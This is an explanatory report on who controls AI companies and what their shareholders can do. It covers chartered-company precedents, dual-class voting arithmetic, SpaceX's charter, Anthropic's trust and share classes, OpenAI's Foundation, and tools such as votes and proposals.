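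The UK Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* required the East India Company to hold its property in trust for the Crown and limited its shareholders to a fixed dividend. They could still vote, but economically they had become lenders to the government of India.

Someone who held £1,000 of stock throughout received £105 a year, or about £4,200 over the forty years, and then £2,000 on redemption, for a total of about £6,200. Discounted at 4% a year, those payments were worth about £2,495 in 1834, most of it from the dividends. Whether this was a good investment depended on the price the holder had paid, since £1,000 was only the stock's face value.

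Shareholders continued to receive these £105 payments for sixteen years after the company stopped governing. Under the *Charter Act 1853*, the Crown began to appoint some of the directors. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament passed *An Act for the better Government of India* in 1858, which put the company's territories under the Crown.

Hansard for March 1873 records Parliament's decision to redeem the East India stock dividend. The proprietors objected that the government wanted to take over the guarantee fund before paying them, and in April a minister replied that an amendment had met their main complaint, according to Hansard. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the dividend on 30 April 1874.

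The holder of £1,000 of the company's stock could take £2,000 in cash or apply to exchange the stock for government securities, on terms printed in The Edinburgh Gazette. The securities were either £2,000 of India stock, which paid £80 a year, or £2,200 of annuities, which paid £66. The government offered only enough of these to cover about 39% of the company's stock, so holders had to take cash for most of it. The British Library's *Commutation of East India Stock, Vol 1* lists applications from as early as 9 January that the India Office refused because it had no India stock left. The company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874.

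### Why control went before the money

Governments took control because they cared about how the companies used their power. The Dutch state wanted a war against Spain, and the British state wanted to decide how India was ruled. Neither aim required taking the shareholders' dividends. In 1833, keeping the dividend also secured the proprietors' consent, at little cost to the British government because Indian taxpayers would pay it. Some proprietors objected to burdening the people of India, but they lost the vote. The Batavian Republic had no similar reason to be generous because the company it took over was insolvent and its shareholders had little bargaining power left.

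Governing did not reliably make shareholders rich. The British South Africa Company ruled what is now Zimbabwe from the 1890s until 1923, but it paid its first dividend only in 1924, after it had given up governing and received £3.75 million from the British state. An AI company with similar powers might also spend its profits on keeping and using those powers.

### How far the comparison holds

States delegated to the chartered companies most of the power they held. The charters expired, and at each renewal the state could change the terms and shareholders could bargain. But Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the English East India Company acted as a government from its early decades and drew authority from Asian rulers as well as from the Crown. It still depended on Parliament for its monopoly and its legal existence. If an AI company's power came from what its models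 could do, that power would not come up for renewal, even though a state had incorporated the company.

Each of these companies was also subject to a stronger state. The English company had more than 200,000 soldiers in India, but Parliament could take away its power to govern there by passing an act. The Dutch case is less clear, because the directors and the officials who should have restrained them were often the same people. Still, neither company could safely defy its home state, so neither met the last of the five tests of quasi-sovereign power.

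This difference could help or hurt an AI company's shareholders. Parliament took away the proprietors' control but protected their dividend. If no state could compel an AI company, none could take away its shareholders' votes, but none could make the people in charge pay the shareholders either. The closest precedent is the Dutch company before 1623. Its directors withheld accounts for two decades because the authorities allowed it, so even they depended on the authorities' support.

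The protesters of 1622 had influence because the government needed their money for another company. AI investors have similar influence as long as labs need outside capital to pay for computing power. They would lose most of that influence if a lab could finance its own growth.

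## How founders keep control with a minority of the shares

AI companies need outside capital, and founders who sell shares to raise it normally give up votes. Dual-class shares let founders sell most of a company and still hold a majority of the votes. In the usual version, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founders keep Class B "supervoting" shares with ten. Both classes have the same claim to dividends and to what is left on liquidation.

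### The arithmetic of ten votes

Suppose that supervoting shares make up a fraction x of a company's equity, and ordinary shares the rest. The supervoting shares then cast this fraction of the votes:

V = 10x / (10x + 1 − x) = 10x / (1 + 9x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. For example, a founder with 10 of a company's 100 shares casts 100 votes against everyone else's 90. A founder with 20% of the shares has 71% of the votes.

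Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs for control. If a fraction n of the equity has no vote, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over (1 − n)/11 of the equity. About 45% of the shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no vote, so ten-vote shares making up about 5% of its equity would be enough.

The formula overstates Elon Musk's voting power at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Sen, Kerber and McGee, reporting for Reuters in May 2026, put his stake at 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, but the formula gives 88% of the votes for that much equity. It assumes that all of Musk's shares carry ten votes and that nobody else's do. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), however, 849.5 million of his shares are ordinary Class A, and other people hold 8.4% of the ten-vote Class B shares.

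Based on the share counts in that filing, Musk would have about 6.07 billion of 13.08 billion shares after the offering, or 46.4%. The earlier figure of 42.5% seems to leave out 1.3 billion shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. With 46.4%, the formula gives Musk 89.6% of the votes. Counting Musk's Class A shares at one vote each reduces this to 88.3%, and counting the other Class B holders' shares at ten votes each reduces it further to 82.4%. The final prospectus also gives 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares offered to them, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

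Musk has more votes than he needs, so SpaceX can pay for acquisitions with new Class A shares without him losing control. The brokerage Webull calculates that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, would reduce Musk's share of the vote by less than one percentage point.

### Other companies

Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta (Chatman 2026, *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance*). If he owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares and few others, that works out to about 13.5% of the equity. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of the votes at Alphabet only if they vote together.

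Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, has given its three founders Class F shares with a variable number of votes. The number rises or falls to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of the vote, and some of their other shares can take them above 50%. Two of the three founders decide how to vote the Class F shares. The arrangement lasts as long as the founders own 100 million shares between them. Anthropic's founders similarly have a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote.

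| Company | Votes per share | Who has control | Their share of the votes | Equity behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Elon Musk | About 82% | About 46%, including shares not yet earned |
| Meta | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class C: none | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Just over half | Ten-vote shares are about 7% of all shares |
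| Palantir | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class F: variable | Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel together | About half, sometimes more | At least 100 million shares, or about 4% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | 1 | Nobody | No holder is close to half | Not applicable |

Shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could in principle replace the whole board against the chief executive's wishes, but those of the other four companies would need votes from the founders to do so.

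### How SpaceX protects Musk's position

SpaceX's charter gives Musk more protection than the ten-vote shares alone would. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which comes to five of the eight. All the shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive, and after the offering he would own 91.6% of Class B. Most companies' boards can dismiss the chief executive, but SpaceX's other seven directors could not dismiss Musk even if they all agreed.

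The right to elect 51% of the board lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, as the Council of Institutional Investors (CII) complained in a letter to the company in June 2026. Musk can therefore keep control with far fewer shares than the one-eleventh rule suggests. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk only has to own more Class B shares than the remaining holders combined. The others now own about 477 million, or 3.6% of the company. Once the restrictions on selling end in June 2027, Musk could sell nearly all his shares above 3.6% of the equity and still choose most of the board. If the other holders sold too, he could keep control with an even smaller stake.

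Musk might keep control even with shares he has not yet earned. In early 2026 the board granted him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares. One billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on similar market values and on enormous data centres in space. Ervine (2026) notes in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that the Mars award has no time limit.

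Musk can already vote all these restricted shares. At Tesla, he cannot vote his performance shares until he meets the targets, according to Chatman. The restricted shares add only about four points to Musk's share of the general vote, which he would control without them. But if he sold every other share he owned, the restricted shares would still make up 73% of Class B, enough to elect five directors and block his own removal. The award requires Musk to stay employed by SpaceX, but his employment depends largely on the Class B vote.

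SpaceX's charter allows it to issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Shares transferred within the family keep their ten votes each, so Musk's heirs could inherit control of the company.

Because Musk has more than half the votes for directors, SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. SpaceX's board considers five of its eight members independent, so for now it would meet the first requirement anyway. But SpaceX does rely on the exemption for its committee on pay and nominations, because the board does not consider one of the committee's three members, Antonio Gracias, independent. Gracias runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts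 worth about $20.2 billion.

### What happens to dual-class companies as they age

Dual-class shares have become much more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports data on American stock market listings from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

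Ritter also compared the first three years of returns on technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with the returns on similar stocks. Dual-class companies outperformed by about 19 percentage points, while single-class companies underperformed by 2.4. This is evidence against the view that unequal votes simply harm investors, but only weak evidence that they help, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on them. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades.

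Studies that follow companies for longer find that the advantage fades. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and compared their market values relative to their assets. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but lost that lead within about six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely also found that as dual-class companies mature, they lose value relative to others and become less efficient. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose supervoting shares had an expiry date with companies that had permanent ones. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but after seven years or more the companies with permanent supervoting shares had considerably lower valuations.

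None of these studies assigned voting structures at random, so founders who agree to an expiry date may run better companies for other reasons. Still, the results and Ritter's fit the same pattern, in which investors do well under founder control early on and worse later.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock" (2017) that a founder's control may become less beneficial to shareholders over time. A founder's particular skills matter most when a company is young. Markets and technology then change, the founder ages, and control may pass to an heir who has no special talent for the business. Many founders also gradually sell shares while keeping control, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

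Suppose a controller with 10% of the equity can make a decision that costs the company $1 billion but is worth $150 million to the controller, perhaps because it benefits another of the controller's businesses. The controller loses $100 million on the shares but gains $50 million overall, while the other shareholders lose $900 million. With half the equity, the controller would lose $500 million on the shares and would have no reason to make the decision.

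For the same reason, a controller may keep a dual-class structure that other shareholders would be better off without. If equal votes would make a company worth $10 billion more, a controller with 10% of the shares would gain only $1 billion, and might well value control more than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore did not expect controllers to give up such structures voluntarily.

Musk's incentives are better than those of the controller in this example because he has a very large stake in SpaceX. SpaceX tells investors that this stake gives him a reason to make the company succeed, but warns that he has no obligation to keep the stake once the restrictions on selling end.

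### Founder control or a time limit

Defenders of founder control argue that outside shareholders can't always recognise a good long-term plan. In "Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision" (2016), Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that an entrepreneur may see value in a project that nobody else can yet verify, and needs secure control so that impatient investors can't stop it early. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used such control to fund bets that took a decade to pay off, but that it entrenched failure at many other companies.

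In 2022, Mark Zuckerberg's votes protected Meta's very expensive virtual reality project from shareholders who wanted to shrink it, but they did not make him indifferent to the share price. The virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion that year, and the share price fell by nearly two-thirds. In an open letter, the investment firm Altimeter urged him to cut staff and spend much less. His votes allowed him to ignore the letter, and he kept funding virtual reality, but within weeks he announced 11,000 layoffs. The share price recovered strongly the next year.

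At an AI company, a founder who can resist short-term pressure could also delay a dangerous model that shareholders want to sell. But a founder with ten votes per share is just as free to release the model over their objections. Whether founder control makes an AI company safer depends on the founder and on who inherits the shares.

Some investors trust the founder. Joel Shulman, whose firm manages a fund that holds SpaceX, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk in control. Chatman, a law professor, asks why the law should forbid founder control if the company discloses it and investors accept it. American securities law mostly requires companies to tell the truth about their shares, and doesn't stop investors from buying bad ones. But Chatman concedes that the argument from consent is weaker for people whose pension or index fund has to buy shares in every large company.

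Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a compromise in which supervoting shares would expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller voted to extend them. The CII favours a limit of seven years or less. Such limits are workable. The discount website Groupon went public in 2011 with shares that carried 150 votes each, and its charter made all its shares equal five years later.

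In "The Problem of Sunsets" (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object that any fixed date is arbitrary and could remove a founder in the middle of a successful project, or tempt one to sell the company before the deadline. They prefer limits tied to events, such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's shares. These limits deal well with heirs and with founders who have cashed out, but they do nothing about a founder who stays, keeps a large stake and becomes bad at the job. A renewal vote covers that case and lets a successful founder continue, so it is the better default given the evidence about older companies.

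AI companies may move too fast for either kind of limit to help much. The studies suggest that founder control becomes costly after roughly six to ten years, but they mostly cover companies that grew at an ordinary pace. Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached a value of $1.5 trillion in five years. If a lab gained quasi-sovereign power in its first decade as a listed company, its founders could make the most important decisions before a ten-year limit took effect.

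### The votes that weak shares keep

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, gives even non-voting shares a vote in a few cases. Under section 242(b)(2) of its corporation law, the holders of a class vote separately on any charter change that would worsen the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares. They also vote on changes to the shares' par value (a nominal figure of little practical importance) and to the number of shares the company may issue in their class, though the charter can remove the vote on numbers. If a company wanted to abolish Class A shareholders' right to the same dividend as Class B, a majority of Class A would have to agree, without counting the founder's Class B shares.

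Courts read this protection narrowly. In 1942 the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders had no separate vote when a company authorised more shares that ranked ahead of theirs, because their own rights stayed the same and only their relative position got worse. In 2024 it applied similar reasoning to Fox and Snap. Both companies had changed their charters to protect officers from some claims for damages, without a vote by the holders of their non-voting shares. Those holders argued that they had lost part of their power to sue. The court ruled that they were not entitled to a vote, because the power to sue belongs to shareholders in general and is not a special right of any class.

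Google's founders used this gap to protect their control. In 2012 they proposed a class of non-voting shares, which would let the company issue stock without diluting their votes. Class A holders had no separate veto, and the founders had enough votes to pass the proposal themselves. Shareholders sued, and Google settled by promising to compensate holders if the new shares traded too far below Class A in their first year. It paid about $522 million in 2015, well under 1% of the company's value, which suggests that investors put a low price on votes that cannot change the outcome.

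Delaware regulates mergers and charter amendments under different sections, and the merger section requires a majority of all the voting shares but no separate majority of each class. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a controller can therefore use a merger to make some changes that Class A holders could have blocked if they had been proposed as charter amendments.

SpaceX's Class A holders have even less protection. The company is incorporated in Texas, where the law also provides for class votes but lets companies opt out, and SpaceX has opted out. It can reclassify or cancel Class A shares, or create a class that ranks above them, without a separate Class A vote. Its charter entitles every class to the same dividend, but Class A holders have no separate vote on changing that either. They would vote on such a change together with Class B, and Musk would have about 82% of the votes.

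## Control by trusts and foundations at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors. At OpenAI, a charity with about a quarter of the equity chooses all of them. Elon Musk, by contrast, controls SpaceX but also owns nearly half of it, so he loses money when its shares fall. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors may sometimes put other interests ahead of shareholders' returns.

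### What the balancing duty requires

Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does not specify how much weight directors must give to shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term. Directors meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board would have a reasonable defence whether it gave up $10 billion of profit to make a model safer or released a risky model to earn $10 billion.

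Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, even though directors must also consider the people affected by the company. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2% of Anthropic is worth about $30 billion, the $2 million threshold applies. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a group would need about 22,500 shares, which most individuals could not afford but a large fund easily could.

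OpenAI was unlisted and worth about $500 billion when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so shareholders would have needed to hold about $10 billion of its stock to bring the same lawsuit. If OpenAI listed its shares, they would need only $2 million. In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

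Even shareholders who can sue could usually win only an order changing the decision, because Delaware lets a company protect directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages for breaching their duty to balance competing interests. The duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to, which is why Anthropic added a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as the company's main innovation on the basic legal form.

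### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates money from votes more completely than the dual-class companies do. Three of its five classes carry no claim to money at all.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder | How it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | The public, founders and other investors | Does not convert |
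| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders | Not stated on the prospectus's cover |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
| N | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
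| T (one share) | Elects and removes most of the board | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No expiry date |

The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 carried by all the Class A shares combined, however many exist. Anthropic can therefore issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' majority, and the founders can give away almost all their own stock without losing it. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 9% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their equity and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did, they would together own less than 0.2% of the company. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they would lose their majority long before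 their holdings fell that low.

This affects the founders' incentives. If they owned 0.2% of Anthropic, a decision that cost the company $100 billion would cost the seven of them less than $200 million in total. They would lose little by giving up profit for safety, and only slightly more by making a serious commercial mistake. A founder who gives away shares may still control the votes on them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that chief executive Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

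Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how Class F votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, Class F follows the split among the Class A votes, giving public shareholders influence over the outcome. This cannot happen when all seven vote yes or no, but it could if one abstained or left and the others split three to three. If only three founders remained, two of them would control 50.1% of the vote.

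Once the founders leave and Class F ends, Class A will decide the general vote, but the public will still not control the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and the trust will still choose most of the directors. Even if Class T also disappeared, replacing a majority of seven directors would take two annual elections, and the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

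### Directors, mergers and model releases

Anthropic fills three of its seven board seats by general vote, and the founders can win all three without anyone else's support. The trust fills the other four, one of which requires additional approval. Class A shareholders therefore cannot elect any director whom both the founders and the trust oppose, and Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that they generally cannot affect elections "regardless of how they vote".

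The trust holds a board majority only when its seats are filled. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. During those months, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break tied board votes, so the vacancy gave him the deciding vote whenever the board split evenly.

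A merger needs approval from the board and then from a majority of the votes. Suppose a bidder offered 50% more than the $83 at which Anthropic first sold its shares. Directors chosen by the trust could reject the offer without a shareholder vote. If the board approved it, the founders alone could block or approve the deal, even if every Class A shareholder disagreed. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold Class N shares and would have no ordinary vote.

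Executives decide whether to delay a model under the board's supervision, without a shareholder vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors to stop the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the four they control and appoint others, who could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

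That power is strong but possibly slow, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, loops reports. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the board to decide matters such as whether to release a model.

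### Who can overrule the trust

Critics doubted the trust's independence long before Anthropic went public. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently override or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the 2024 charter, which Anthropic has since replaced, allowed changes to the trust's powers if 75% of the board and a set proportion of shareholders agreed. By October 2026, loops could find no clause in the charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such clause must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

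The listing changed who might use such a power. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employee shares, which became Class E, that would break ties on some corporate matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it. Many employees also own stock, so they have a financial reason to object if the trustees sacrifice too much profit. Public shareholders might benefit from that, but they cannot start the process.

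The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Each term lasts one year, and the trustees can renew it without limit or drop a colleague by declining to renew. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but this does not give the committee a veto. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee under an exemption for controlled companies.

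Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee in October.

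Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' experience supports him, though people who have run large institutions may be better than AI specialists at confronting a chief executive.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later raised money through a company that the charity controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation's control comes from its power to appoint and remove every director of the company, not from its 26% stake. Anthropic's trust chooses only four of seven directors.

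The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, because they supervise charities and OpenAI's assets belonged to one. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted several conditions. One that especially matters to shareholders requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance safety against profit.

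The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to the company's safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director there. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

In practice the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap heavily, so many of the people who supervise the company for the Foundation also help to run it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has added some separation. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Normally, though, Sam Altman or someone he designates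 decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene to stop the release.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's charity used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had clear legal authority to do this. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

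Within days of the board dismissing Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that sale at risk. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the board had acted within its authority and that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had caused the dismissal.

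Altman's return was good for investors, but it came from the leverage of OpenAI's employees and Microsoft rather than from any right attached to the investors' shares. The employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them and supply the computers they needed. A small shareholder had no such leverage and benefited only because the employees and Microsoft wanted the same thing. If the employees had sided with the board, the investors would have had little recourse.

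The same thing could happen to Anthropic's trust. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff threatened to follow him, the trustees could legally hold firm, but they might be left with a company without the people who build its models. Anthropic's structure also gives the founders and employees formal votes, whereas OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 without needing them.

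### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic faced an easier test on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Public shareholders had no vote on either decision.

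The announcement went somewhat further than the prospectus had suggested. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would insist on an industry-wide arrangement. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

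Anthropic could also afford a six-week delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion before the offering. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the sale, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year from 30 September. Many companies without a special trust or a founder share also delay products by six weeks.

The delay is evidence that Anthropic's managers will make some sacrifice for safety soon after listing. It is weak evidence about the trust, because Amodei, the chief executive, wanted the delay. The trust would face a harder test if he wanted to train or release a model and the directors chosen by the trustees did not, especially if a rival was about to overtake Anthropic.

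### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way a company with decent shareholders can end up pursuing only profit. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by dumping waste that does $300 million of damage. Its shareholders might vote against this if asked. But a bidder who plans to dump the waste can offer them slightly more than the current share price. One small shareholder's refusal would almost never stop the takeover, so each has a reason to sell, and the new owner dumps the waste.

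"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and doubted that their unusual structures could withstand commercial pressure. Anthropic has blocked the route that Hart and Zingales described, since a bidder who bought every Class A share would still control neither the general vote nor the board. OpenAI's Foundation can likewise keep its board no matter who buys the company's shares.

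Employees can still exert commercial pressure, as they did in 2023, and so can the companies that finance and supply a lab. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. According to Rijo, Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A lab that must meet revenue targets to receive funding has a strong reason to release models on time, even if none of its directors cares about the share price. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

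The best reply to the note is that people without a financial stake can resist when others won't. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason the company insulated its trustees from financial interest in Anthropic. They don't gain from a takeover premium or lose money when the share price falls. But disinterested trustees cannot stop engineers from leaving or make a lender more patient. The evidence so far favors the note's argument. The one time a board defied its chief executive, employees and investors, it lost within a week, while the delay of November 2026 cost little and faced no known internal opposition.

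### Who holds the trustees to account

OpenAI's Foundation answers to state attorneys general, who can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its mission. The conditions OpenAI agreed to in October 2025 also give Delaware and California specific promises to enforce. But the attorneys general protect the charity's purpose and have no duty to protect investors. They are also politicians, with limited staff to supervise a very complicated company.

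Anthropic's trust has no known agreement of this kind with a state. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the company could enforce the trust's terms, and so could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. It is hard to judge how much that right is worth without the details, and on 22 October 2026 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. According to loops, the trust also does not have to make its own public filings. In practice, the main checks on the trustees are one another and, if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees acting together.

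Shareholders therefore have to rely on the controllers' incentives, which differ at the two companies. The OpenAI Foundation loses 26 cents for every dollar the company's value falls, so it shares other shareholders' interest in profit but may be reluctant to halt a lucrative model. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing when the company's value falls, so they are better placed to stop a dangerous model but have no financial reason to avoid stopping a safe one by mistake.

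## What minority shareholders can do with votes, proposals and sales

Minority shareholders who distrust an AI company's controllers can vote against its directors, put proposals on the ballot, press managers in private or in public, sell their shares, or refuse to buy new ones. Votes rarely change anything at a company with a controller, and withholding money can work only while the company needs it.

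### Voting against directors

Shareholders elect directors at the annual meeting, and most vote in advance at no cost. At many large American companies, including Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the board decides whether to accept. A shareholder who wants a different director must nominate one and send voting materials to the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

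In 2021, the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, spent about $12.5 million running rival candidates for the company's board and won three of the twelve seats. It succeeded largely because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, supported some of its candidates.

Shareholders could not repeat this at Meta without Mark Zuckerberg's votes. In 2026, John Elkann, a Meta director who had missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings the year before, kept his seat with 82.7% of the votes cast. Without Zuckerberg's votes, his support would have been 44.6%, according to *Meta AGM Results*.

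Campaigns against directors often fail even at companies without a controlling shareholder. In April 2026, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups asked Amazon's shareholders to remove four directors for keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that all four were re-elected, with only 6% to 10% of votes against each. In an earlier campaign over Amazon's treatment of its workers, one director was re-elected despite an estimated 27% of outside shares voting against her, according to the New York City Comptroller's *In a Stinging Rebuke, Amazon Shareholders Vote 27% of Outside Shares* (2022).

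### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

A shareholder proposal is usually a request to the board, such as to publish a report, so the board can ignore it even if a majority votes for it. Even small shareholders can submit proposals. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, a company must print a proposal of up to 500 words in its own voting materials. The shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

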